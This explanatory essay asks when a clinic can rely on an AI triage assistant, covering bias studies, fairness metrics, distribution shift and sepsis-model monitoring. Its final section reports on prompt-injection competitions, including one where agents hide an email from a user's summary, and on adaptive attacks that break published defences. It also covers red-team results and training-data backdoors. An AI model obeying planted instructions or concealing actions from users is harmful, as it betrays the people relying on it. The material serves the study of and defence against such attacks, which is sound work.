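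Aljohani and colleagues tested ten openly available models on children's emergency cases, adding one phrase at a time. They dropped one model from the bias analysis because it seldom gave the same answer twice. For Qwen2.5-7B, stating that a family needed an interpreter changed the rating in 26% of 352 cases, but stating that the family spoke English changed it in 19%. The 26% alone is therefore not strong evidence of bias.

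The model was more cautious about children whose families needed an interpreter. Mentioning an interpreter raised the urgency the model assigned in 17.1% of cases and lowered it in 8.8%, while mentioning English raised it in 4.8% and lowered it in 14.2%. After the researchers trained the model further on triage cases, the two phrases had nearly the same effect.

An average can hide large changes like these. Across all the phrases, GPT-OSS-120B changed its rating in 41% of cases, but the average change was less than a hundredth of a level, because about half the changes raised the rating and the rest lowered it.

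These results are only weak reassurance for the clinic. The experiment added a note about an interpreter but left the medical description in fluent English, so it did not test whether a model understands a patient who writes "my heart is walking too fast". To test that, the clinic could ask second-language speakers to describe the same symptoms in their own words and see whether the assistant's labels change.

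Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss the worst-served patients. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, varied sex and race together and found that differences between the sexes were larger in some racial groups. They also cite an earlier study of only 45 cases in which demographic details had no effect on a model's triage performance.

In hiring, the direction of bias has changed between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applicants identical apart from their names, with 24,024 pairs per model for race. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviewing applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed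 no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

The direction of a model's bias can also depend on what it has to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of that gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three of the four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of the four acting as a senior expert. An employer who tested a model only on interview decisions might conclude that it favoured women, then use it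 to set salaries that favoured men.

Keita and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. The resulting gaps in interview rates favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points.

### Why a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another

The clinic could ask for every group to have the same miss rate, the same false positive rate (the share of routine messages that the assistant marks urgent), or the same precision (the share of "urgent" verdicts that are right). All three seem reasonable, but an assistant usually can't satisfy them together.

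Chouldechova explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If *p* is a group's base rate, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

This follows from counting messages. The urgent messages the assistant catches make up *p* × (1 − miss rate) of all messages. Multiplying that share by the number of false alarms per caught message, which precision determines, gives false alarms as a share of all messages. Dividing the result by the share of routine messages, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. For the clinic as a whole, this is 0.04/0.96 × 960/380 × 0.95, or 10%.

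If two groups have different base rates, at least one of the other quantities must also differ, except in special cases such as a system that never raises a false alarm. Suppose 4% of younger patients' messages are urgent, compared with 20% of those from patients over 75. The table shows the results for 1,000 messages from each group when the assistant equalises two of the three measures.

| | Younger patients | Over 75: same miss and false positive rates | Over 75: same precision and miss rate | Over 75: same precision and false positive rate |
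|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 40 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Missed | 2 | 10 | 10 | 168 |
| False alarms | 96 | 80 | 480 | 80 |
| "Urgent" verdicts that are right | 28% | 70% | 28% | 28% |
| "Routine" verdicts that are wrong | 0.23% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 19% |

Equalizing precision would make no sense here. The assistant would have to flag 60% of older patients' routine messages, or miss 84% of their urgent ones, to make an "urgent" label wrong as often for them as for younger patients.

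The right measure depends on what the clinic does with the output. Nobody reads messages marked "routine", so the share of them that are actually urgent must be below the 0.5% limit in each group. An assistant with the same miss rate for all ages exceeds that limit for older patients. To meet it without raising more false alarms, the assistant could miss no more than about 1.8% of older patients' urgent messages, compared with 5% for younger patients.

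But the error limit alone would permit serious neglect of a group that rarely has emergencies. If only 0.4% of a group's messages were urgent, an assistant that marked all of them routine would be wrong 0.4% of the time and meet the limit, while missing every emergency in that group. The clinic therefore also needs a maximum miss rate for each group. It can't get that rate from the cost calculation, so it has to set it by deciding what it owes each patient.

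Other tasks need other measures. If the clinic sent an ambulance for every "urgent" verdict, it would care more about false alarms. If it used the scores to fill a programme with limited places, it should check whether people with the same score are equally ill, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias. An employer screening job applicants should compare how often the system rejects qualified people from each group.

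A model can pass one check and fail another. At each urgency level that DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned, hospitals had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other, so its ratings meant nearly the same thing for both sexes. Yet it was twice as likely to lower a patient's urgency rating for being a woman as for being a man.

### When bias defeats reliance, and for whom

When an AI system is biased against one group, staff can still rely on it for everyone else if they can recognise that group's messages when they arrive. If patients' records list their preferred language, nurses can read the 433 "routine" messages from second-language patients themselves. This takes 433 units a month and prevents misses worth up to 1,800 units.

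If the clinic can't tell which messages come from the group, relying on all the labels is still better overall than reading every message, because the overall error rate is below the limit. But nearly half of the group's urgent messages would go unread. Karnatak and colleagues would consider this unequal treatment enough to make reliance unwarranted. A clinic that agrees has to stop relying on "routine" labels for everyone until it can identify the group or find a better assistant.

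An AI system also can't be relied on for anyone if the test itself is biased. If the clinic had used reply times to decide which old messages were urgent, its error rates would be unreliable for every patient. Clinicians would need to judge the messages again before the clinic could rely on any of the labels.

A lean is easier to deal with if its size and direction are stable. If estimated waiting times are always about an hour too long, staff can subtract an hour. If a model favours the first option listed, the clinic can ask it twice, reversing the options the second time, and have a nurse decide when the answers disagree. The clinic can also test the same messages with and without a patient's "I'm sure it's nothing" to see whether the remark sways the assistant too much. Nemotron's changes had almost no consistent direction, so no such adjustment would fix them.

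When a system's errors lean one way, staff can sometimes compensate by changing how they respond to its labels. Gemini-3-Flash rated 78% of level 1 emergency cases, the most urgent, as level 2. A hospital that knew this could have a clinician immediately see all patients it rates level 2, if it had enough clinicians.

Another correction is to lower the threshold score at which a system flags a message as urgent, but this produces more false alarms. When Basu and colleagues adjusted a simple word-based program until it caught 85.5% of hazards, it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. Lowering the threshold works well only if the system usually scores urgent messages higher than routine ones.

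A correction that helps one model can harm another. When Young and Matthews added an instruction to be fair, Gemini-3-Flash became less biased against women, with no loss of accuracy. The same instruction made Mistral-Small-3.2 less accurate and more sensitive to gender: swapping the patient's gender changed its rating in 34.3% of cases, up from 12.7%. The clinic would have to retest its own assistant after adding such an instruction, even if the supplier could show that it had worked elsewhere.

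## Checking whether conditions have changed since testing

A test result describes the patients, messages and software from the weeks when the clinic ran the test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data keep changing. The assistant's figures of 95% and 90% have one too, and the clinic has to work out which changes would make them out of date.

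### What can change

Call a message *x* and its right label *y*. P(*x*) is how common each kind of message is, P(*y*) is how common each label is, and P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a label is right for a message with given wording. Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which of these changes:

- **Different inputs (covariate shift):** P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) does not. The clinic replaces its open text box with an app form that allows only 200 characters, so the assistant receives many more terse messages. Each one means what it would have meant before.
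- **A different base rate (label shift):** P(*y*) changes but P(*x* | *y*) does not. In an epidemic more patients are seriously ill, but they describe their symptoms as such patients always have.
- **A different right answer (concept shift):** P(*y* | *x*) changes because the meaning of the message has changed. Doctors start prescribing a drug that occasionally destroys white blood cells, so "a bit of a sore throat" from someone taking it now calls for a blood test the same day.

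An epidemic of a new disease could bring all of these changes at once. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses "drift" only for gradual changes. The right answer can also differ between places. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* uses thirty invented cases in which American imaging guidelines conflict with another country's.

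When people use a model on its provider's servers, the provider may replace it, perhaps without telling anyone, even if their patients and messages stay the same. A newer model can be better in general but no better at a particular job. *MDIA* (2026) reports that replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in a system for answering clinical questions, with no other changes, moved its score on 525 test cases from 0.610 to 0.594. The drop is within the margin of error, but the developers had hoped for a gain. They got one only after they also corrected how the system passed earlier parts of a conversation to the model.

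### The same assistant in an epidemic

Suppose an epidemic raises the share of urgent messages from 4% to 12%, while the assistant's rates of 95% and 90% stay the same.

| In 10,000 messages | Normal month | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 400 | 1,200 |
| Urgent messages missed | 20 | 60 |
| "Routine" verdicts | 8,660 | 7,980 |
| "Routine" verdicts that are wrong | 0.23% | 0.75% |
| "Urgent" verdicts | 1,340 | 2,020 |
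| "Urgent" verdicts that are right | 28% | 56% |
| All verdicts that are right | 90.2% | 90.6% |

The error rate for "routine" verdicts is now above the 0.5% limit. Leaving those messages unread results in a loss of 60 × 200 = 12,000 units, compared with 7,980 for reading them. The error rate reaches the limit when about 8.3% of messages are urgent, roughly twice the normal share.

The nurses would probably get the opposite impression, because they open only the messages marked urgent, and the share of those that really are urgent has doubled. Overall accuracy has also risen slightly, so the supplier could truthfully report an improvement.

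Base rates also differ between a developer's data and a customer's. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, 48.4% of the training images were abnormal, compared with 27.9% at the hospital that used the system. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal images it flags with the share of flagged images that are abnormal, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. If those two shares started out equal, the lower base rate alone would reduce the score to about 0.74, so something else must explain the other half of the drop. Many of the missed images showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples.

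### A sepsis alert outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

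Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of its alerts were right. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

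The gap may come from how each side counted sepsis as well as from different patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well by that standard if it recognises patients whom clinicians are already treating. The Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

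The choice of sepsis definition can greatly affect measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the same scores from the model's second version against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Still, results for the first version also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 and attributes almost none of the variation to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from external evaluations ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

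COVID-19 then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

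Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let each customer retrain it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems. All four had retrained the second version, so the study can't show how well it works without retraining. When each hospital set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of alerts were still false. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

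### Familiar questions with different answers

Conditions can change for a language model even when every word of its input is familiar. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical exam set and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". The medical content stayed the same, so a model that had reasoned to the original answer should have been able to reject the other options. On 68 questions that a clinician had verified, all six models scored lower after the change. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%.

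That probably overstates the medical weakness. In *None of the Others* (2025), which introduced the technique, some models scored below random guessing. The paper attributes this partly to models having learned from their training text that "none of the others" is seldom right. A model with that habit would fail these questions even if its medical knowledge were sound. *CLEAR* (2026) uses the term "humility deficit" for a related gap between how often a model picks the right answer and how often it chooses "None of the Above" when the right answer is missing.

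Removing the answer options altogether avoids this problem. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions. They averaged 82.3% with the options visible and 50.9% without them. If each question had four options, losing the chance of a lucky guess explains only about 6 points of the 31-point drop. The rest presumably came from losing the options as clues, which patients do not supply.

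*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. One describes a patient on blood thinners, which normally suggests a possible brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. The best model got 52% right, and five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers designed the questions to trip models up, so the 52% score is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary messages. The models tested also date from 2024.

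Newer models have improved most where older ones were weakest. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by about 5 points on ordinary exam questions and by 26 on a harder test of reasoning. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from 2025 all scored above 95% on Japan's medical licensing exam, and that difficult questions and images lowered their scores much less than those of earlier models. But *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) found that both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 answered questions about patients' records less accurately as the number of reasoning steps rose.

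Better reasoning can't give a model facts that emerged after its training. If the drug that damages white blood cells went on sale after the assistant's training data ended, the assistant will still treat a sore throat in a patient taking it as trivial. Access to current documents helps only if the assistant finds and uses the right one, which the legal research tools did not always do.

### Whether these models have an "outside"

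Some people doubt that distribution shift applies to language models at all. Developers train them on so much text that almost any message a patient could write resembles something in it, so there may be no messages that fall outside the training distribution.

This is partly right, because a model trained on millions of medical conversations should handle a new app form much better than a program trained on one clinic's mail. But the epidemic pushed errors past the limit even though none of the messages were unfamiliar, and the new drug changes the right answer to a message that may have been common in the model's training data. Broad training also doesn't stop a provider from replacing the model.

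The objection also rests on the wrong comparison, between the clinic's mail and the training text. The clinic relies on the assistant because of a test on particular messages, and today's messages can differ from those however much text the developers used for training. The clinic usually can't inspect the training text either. AI systems can make mistakes even on familiar material when it is arranged in a new way, as the altered exam questions show, and Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions still made agents fail.

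In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people averaged 71% accuracy on everyday reasoning questions, and their accuracy, like the models', varied with seemingly arbitrary changes in framing. This sensitivity is a reason to test both the nurse and the AI system on the messages they will actually get, but not in itself a reason to prefer the nurse.

### How the clinic could notice

The cheapest check compares statistics of recent messages with those from the test period, such as their length, vocabulary and time of arrival. It needs no one to judge whether a message was urgent. The clinic can also track the assistant's own labels. If *b* is the base rate and the assistant's skill is unchanged, the share of messages it marks urgent is

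0.95*b* + 0.10(1 − *b*) = 0.10 + 0.85*b*.

The system marks 13.4% of messages "urgent" in a normal month and 20.2% in the epidemic. On a day with 333 messages, the count would rise from about 45 to 67, and chance alone would seldom take it above 60, so the clinic could spot the epidemic within a day or two. A replacement model that raised more false alarms could produce the same rise. The nurses, who read these messages anyway, can tell the two apart because the share of "urgent" verdicts that turn out to be right rises in the epidemic and falls with such a model.

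Subasri and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. It compared a model's predictions for old and new patients, and it detected changes in where patients came from and in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests. It did not flag an upgrade to another blood test. It also missed the pandemic when the researchers pooled the whole period, and detected a shift in April 2020 only when they looked at 14 days at a time. A monitor can miss a short crisis if it averages over too long a period, but it will raise alarms about harmless changes if it reacts to every difference.

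Other software scores each message by how much it differs from the test messages, so that staff can read the unusual ones. It would flag a hospital letter pasted into the message box, but not a message about a sore throat, since thousands of patients have written about sore throats.

A monitor that sees only the messages cannot detect a change in the right answer. Its readings and the assistant's labels both depend only on *x*, so if P(*x*) stays the same, the readings will look the same even if P(*y* | *x*) has changed. Suppose 40 patients a month report only a sore throat, and the assistant marks them all routine. Once 30 of them are taking the new drug, misses rise from 20 to 50 and the error rate for "routine" verdicts reaches 0.58%, which is over the limit. The messages could still be identical to last year's, and a monitor could help only if patients began to mention the drug by name.

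Having clinicians reread a random sample of "routine" messages can reveal this, but only if they have heard about the side effect. Otherwise they will make the same mistake as the assistant. The method is also slow. If clinicians reread a tenth of the "routine" messages, the clinic would expect them to find about two misses in a normal month and six in the epidemic. An alarm set at five or more misses would go off falsely in about one normal month in nineteen, and would have a 29% chance of failing to detect the epidemic in its first month.

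The clinic could also track patient outcomes such as hospital admissions, though admissions take time to appear. Outcomes can also make a successful system look like a failing one. If an alert leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the records show an alert with no illness after it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts fell about 65% below its true value, although the model had not changed. They also proved that the error rate among patients without an alert is not distorted in this way, as long as the system affects care only through its alerts. This is useful to the clinic because it mostly needs to check its "routine" verdicts.

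| Check | New app form | Epidemic | New drug | Replaced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message statistics | Yes | If the change is large | No | No |
| Share marked urgent | Sometimes | Yes, within days | No | Often |
| Unusual-message score | For odd messages | No | No | No |
| Rereading a sample | If errors rise | Yes, slowly | If readers know of the side effect | If errors rise |
| Patients' outcomes | If errors rise | Yes, late | Yes, late | If errors rise |
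| Rerunning old test messages | No | No | No | Yes |

### What the clinic can repair without new data

A change in the base rate is the easiest change to correct for. If the assistant produces a score behind each label, the clinic can lower the threshold for labeling a message urgent. Suppose the assistant then catches 97% of urgent messages and passes 85% of routine ones. In the epidemic, it would miss 36 patients instead of 60, and 0.48% of its "routine" verdicts would be wrong, but nurses would read 2,484 messages instead of 2,020. The clinic can calculate these figures from old test results, as long as urgent messages still look the way they did.

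Thresholds do not carry over well from one place to another. The second version of Epic's model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of sepsis cases. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

When only the mix of inputs has changed, the clinic can re-weight its old results. Suppose "routine" verdicts in the old test were wrong 0.6% of the time for short messages and 0.18% for longer ones. If the new app form makes four in five of these messages short, the expected error rate is

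0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 0.18% = 0.52%,

which is just over the limit. More generally, the clinic multiplies each old case by how much more common its kind has become, P_new(*x*)/P_old(*x*). That fails for messages unlike anything in the old test, since there is nothing to multiply, and it gives shaky estimates for kinds that were rare. The clinic then has to collect and judge new messages.

When the right answer changes, updating the system always requires new information, though sometimes a single fact is enough. If patients' records list their drugs, a fixed rule can send every message from a patient on the new drug to a nurse. Adding a warning to the assistant's instructions may also work, but the clinic would need freshly judged messages to find out. If nobody can write a rule for the change, the model needs retraining on recent cases. In Toronto, updating the model when the monitor detected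 a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule, and better than leaving it alone during the pandemic. But training on too long a stretch of data made the model lose some of what it had learned, and tuning it on more data from community hospitals made it worse at academic ones.

The clinic can detect a replaced model by rerunning its old test messages every week. The messages stay the same, so if many more labels change than usually do between runs, the cause is in the software. Some providers also let customers request a dated version of a model, as *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* did with GPT-5.4. This prevents unexpected model changes until the provider retires that version, and the clinic can test its successor in the meantime.

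## Checking what happens when someone wants the system to fail

An epidemic or a new app form can change the messages a clinic receives without anyone trying to mislead the assistant, but a patient who wants a faster answer benefits from one particular mistake and can look for ways to cause it. The clinic's average error rate is based on the messages that happen to arrive, so it is a poor guide to how the assistant would handle the messages she would choose to send.

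### Random tests and deliberate searches

Suppose a fault appears in 0.1% of tries. The chance that someone meets it at least once in *n* independent tries is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63% for 1,000 tries and 95% for 3,000. A test of 600 random messages would miss the fault altogether 55% of the time. If it did turn up once, the clinic could reasonably count it as one more miss. But a person who finds a wording that works can use it in every message, so for her the failure rate goes from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

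Real tries are seldom independent. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen without safeguards, worked 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 20 independent tries would almost certainly succeed, yet the chance of a success within 200 tries was only 78.6%. Presumably some situations were much harder to attack than others, and repeating a failed attack added little. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks can similarly mislead testers, because it may contain the same attack many times. But an opponent who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 1,000 tries.

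### Where an opponent can act

The most direct way to make a system fail is to change its input. In 2013 and 2014, researchers showed that altering an image could make a classifier mislabel it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have since kept breaking published defences with variants of simple, known attacks.

An opponent can also plant text in material that a system reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or the description of a software tool. If the system treats the text as an instruction, even though its author had no authority to give one, this is called an indirect prompt injection. The author does not need to know whose system will read the text. An email with hidden instructions could affect every assistant that summarises an inbox containing it.

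Finally, an opponent can tamper with training data, long before the clinic buys anything.

In 2026, planted text is the main worry for systems that act on a user's behalf. In June, a researcher from the security organisation OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content (TechRepublic, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

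### How exposed a task is

Two systems built on the same model can face very different opponents. To judge how exposed each one is, the clinic can ask who can supply input, what they would gain from an error, how often they can try, and whether they see the result. The table compares the clinic's message sorter with an assistant that answers staff questions from its policy files.

| | Message sorter | Policy assistant |
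|---|---|---|
| Who can supply input | Anyone who can use the website form | Staff who can edit the files |
| What they gain | A quicker reply | Usually little; perhaps a rule that suits them |
| How often they can try | As often as they can send messages | Often, but the file system records who made each edit |
| Whether they see the result | Roughly, from how fast the clinic answers | Yes, if they use the assistant |

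A patient who sends one message a week would need about 19 years to make 1,000 tries, while a program that sends one a second would need about 17 minutes. Patients can also pool what they learn, for example by telling each other in an online group which words get a quick reply.

Limiting the number of tries does not stop an opponent who can practise elsewhere. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes attackers who develop their web pages against one agent and then use them on another they have never queried. Someone with access to the model behind the clinic's system could do the same, and the clinic's logs would contain only the finished attack.

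The policy assistant is safer mainly because few people can write to its files, and those who can have little to gain from making it fail. This advantage is smaller if the "in-house" files include referral letters, invoices or job applications, because outsiders wrote those.

Which label a patient might corrupt also depends on what she gains. Suppose 1,000 people a month with routine messages learn how to get them marked urgent. The "urgent" pile grows from 1,340 to 2,340, and the share that is really urgent falls from 28% to 16%. If nurses read them all, the clinic loses 1,000 units. If they still have time for only 1,340 and take them in no particular order, about 162 urgent patients go unread, a loss of more than 32,000 units. The "routine" verdicts remain almost as reliable as before, because 20 errors among the remaining 7,660 is only 0.26%.

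Few people gain from making an urgent message look routine, but an abusive partner who controls a patient's account might, and so might a vandal. Just 24 such messages a month would push the error rate for "routine" verdicts past the 0.5% limit.

### How often attacks succeed

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. In each scenario, the model had an ordinary task and the attacker controlled one piece of text it would read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its answer to the user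 gave no sign of it.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate as they made more attempts, even against the strongest model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A sample of the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. General ability was only weakly related to resistance to attack, so a buyer cannot infer one from the other.

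These rates do not measure how often attacks happen or succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker seldom does. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. They did not study attackers who could continue the conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers a newer model. On a fixed set of attacks taken from such competitions, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% of the time within 15 tries. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which had trained it on the test scenarios. To test browsing, Anthropic used attacks that people had developed against an earlier model.

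| Task | Tries per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 57% of tries; 38 of 40 scenarios | 13% of tries; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 200 | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.6% of tries; 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

In the coding test, the safeguards stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Yet they fully protected only two more scenarios, because an opponent with 200 tries needs only one success. The share of tries that succeed is therefore a useful measure for a company that expects a single clumsy attempt, but a company facing a persistent opponent needs to know the share of scenarios in which any try succeeds.

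In the coding test, Anthropic diverted requests that resembled hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. Without the extra safeguards, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier to handle, so the result does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest. It does show why a buyer should test the whole service, including any model that handles diverted requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the successor released in November, for which a buyer would need new figures.

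### Why a defence can pass its test and still fail

A fixed test uses attacks written earlier, often against another system. A defence can pass by blocking those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. An opponent who adapts tries an attack, sees what happens, and modifies whichever attempt came closest to working.

Nasr and colleagues applied this method to 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 people, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence repeated the user's request after any outside text to keep the model focused on it. Another used special markers to show which text the model should trust. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search raised that to more than 95% for both. One successful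 attack presented the harmful action as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so emphasising the user's request did not help.

Anthropic's results show that an attack's success depends heavily on the attacker's skill. In coding tests of Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards, an earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of attempts. After Gray Swan trained Shade for longer on more varied attacks, the new version succeeded in 91%. The Decoder had reported that no attack worked on the same model in 129 browser scenarios. These findings can both be true because the tasks and safeguards differed. But someone who had read only about the browser test would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to attack.

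The zero for Fable 5.1 in the browsing test should be read with the same caution. The attackers had practised on Claude Opus 4.7, so the result shows that the new safeguards stop those attacks. It doesn't show what would happen if the attackers practised on the safeguards themselves. Zorz describes research in which training on more examples made agents easier to hijack, so that is not a dependable remedy either.

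Adaptive tests can overstate the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system's details and risk being detected with each try. The clinic's answers to the exposure questions determine how far it should discount a bad result for that reason. It could discount more for the policy assistant than for an open website form.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. One aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

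For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish to the training text. Adding 100 documents did not create a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

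Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. If a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a larger training set gives little protection. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained finished models, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. In another experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

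*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result has limits. Producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly sending out data, and the leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. The result makes poisoning the leading models more plausible, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach one a complicated plan.

A backdoored assistant behaves normally until a message contains the trigger. If none of the 3,500 messages in the clinic's test contains it, the assistant would pass with its usual 0.23%. An opponent would normally need access to the training data to plant the backdoor, and later to the messages to trigger it. Patients could have both if the supplier retrains the assistant on their messages. The clinic should therefore ask where the training examples come from and who checks them.

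### Whether a possible attack is enough to defeat reliance

One answer is that the mere possibility of a successful attack defeats reliance. Nasr and colleagues follow a long-standing rule in security of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. They do not consider a defence robust if any adaptive attack succeeds against it. The same reasoning can be extended to reliance. A clean record shows only that no attack has succeeded so far, or that nobody has noticed one, since a good attack is hard to detect. An attacker may also wait until the clinic is relying on the system most.

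The other answer is that the clinic needs a reason to think somebody has both a motive and access. Patients can lie to a nurse on the phone, and people can forge letters. If the mere possibility of deception defeated reliance, nobody could rely on people or documents either. Henry's belief about the barn is at risk because the imitations are in the town he is visiting. Imitation barns on a film set in another country would give him no reason to doubt it.

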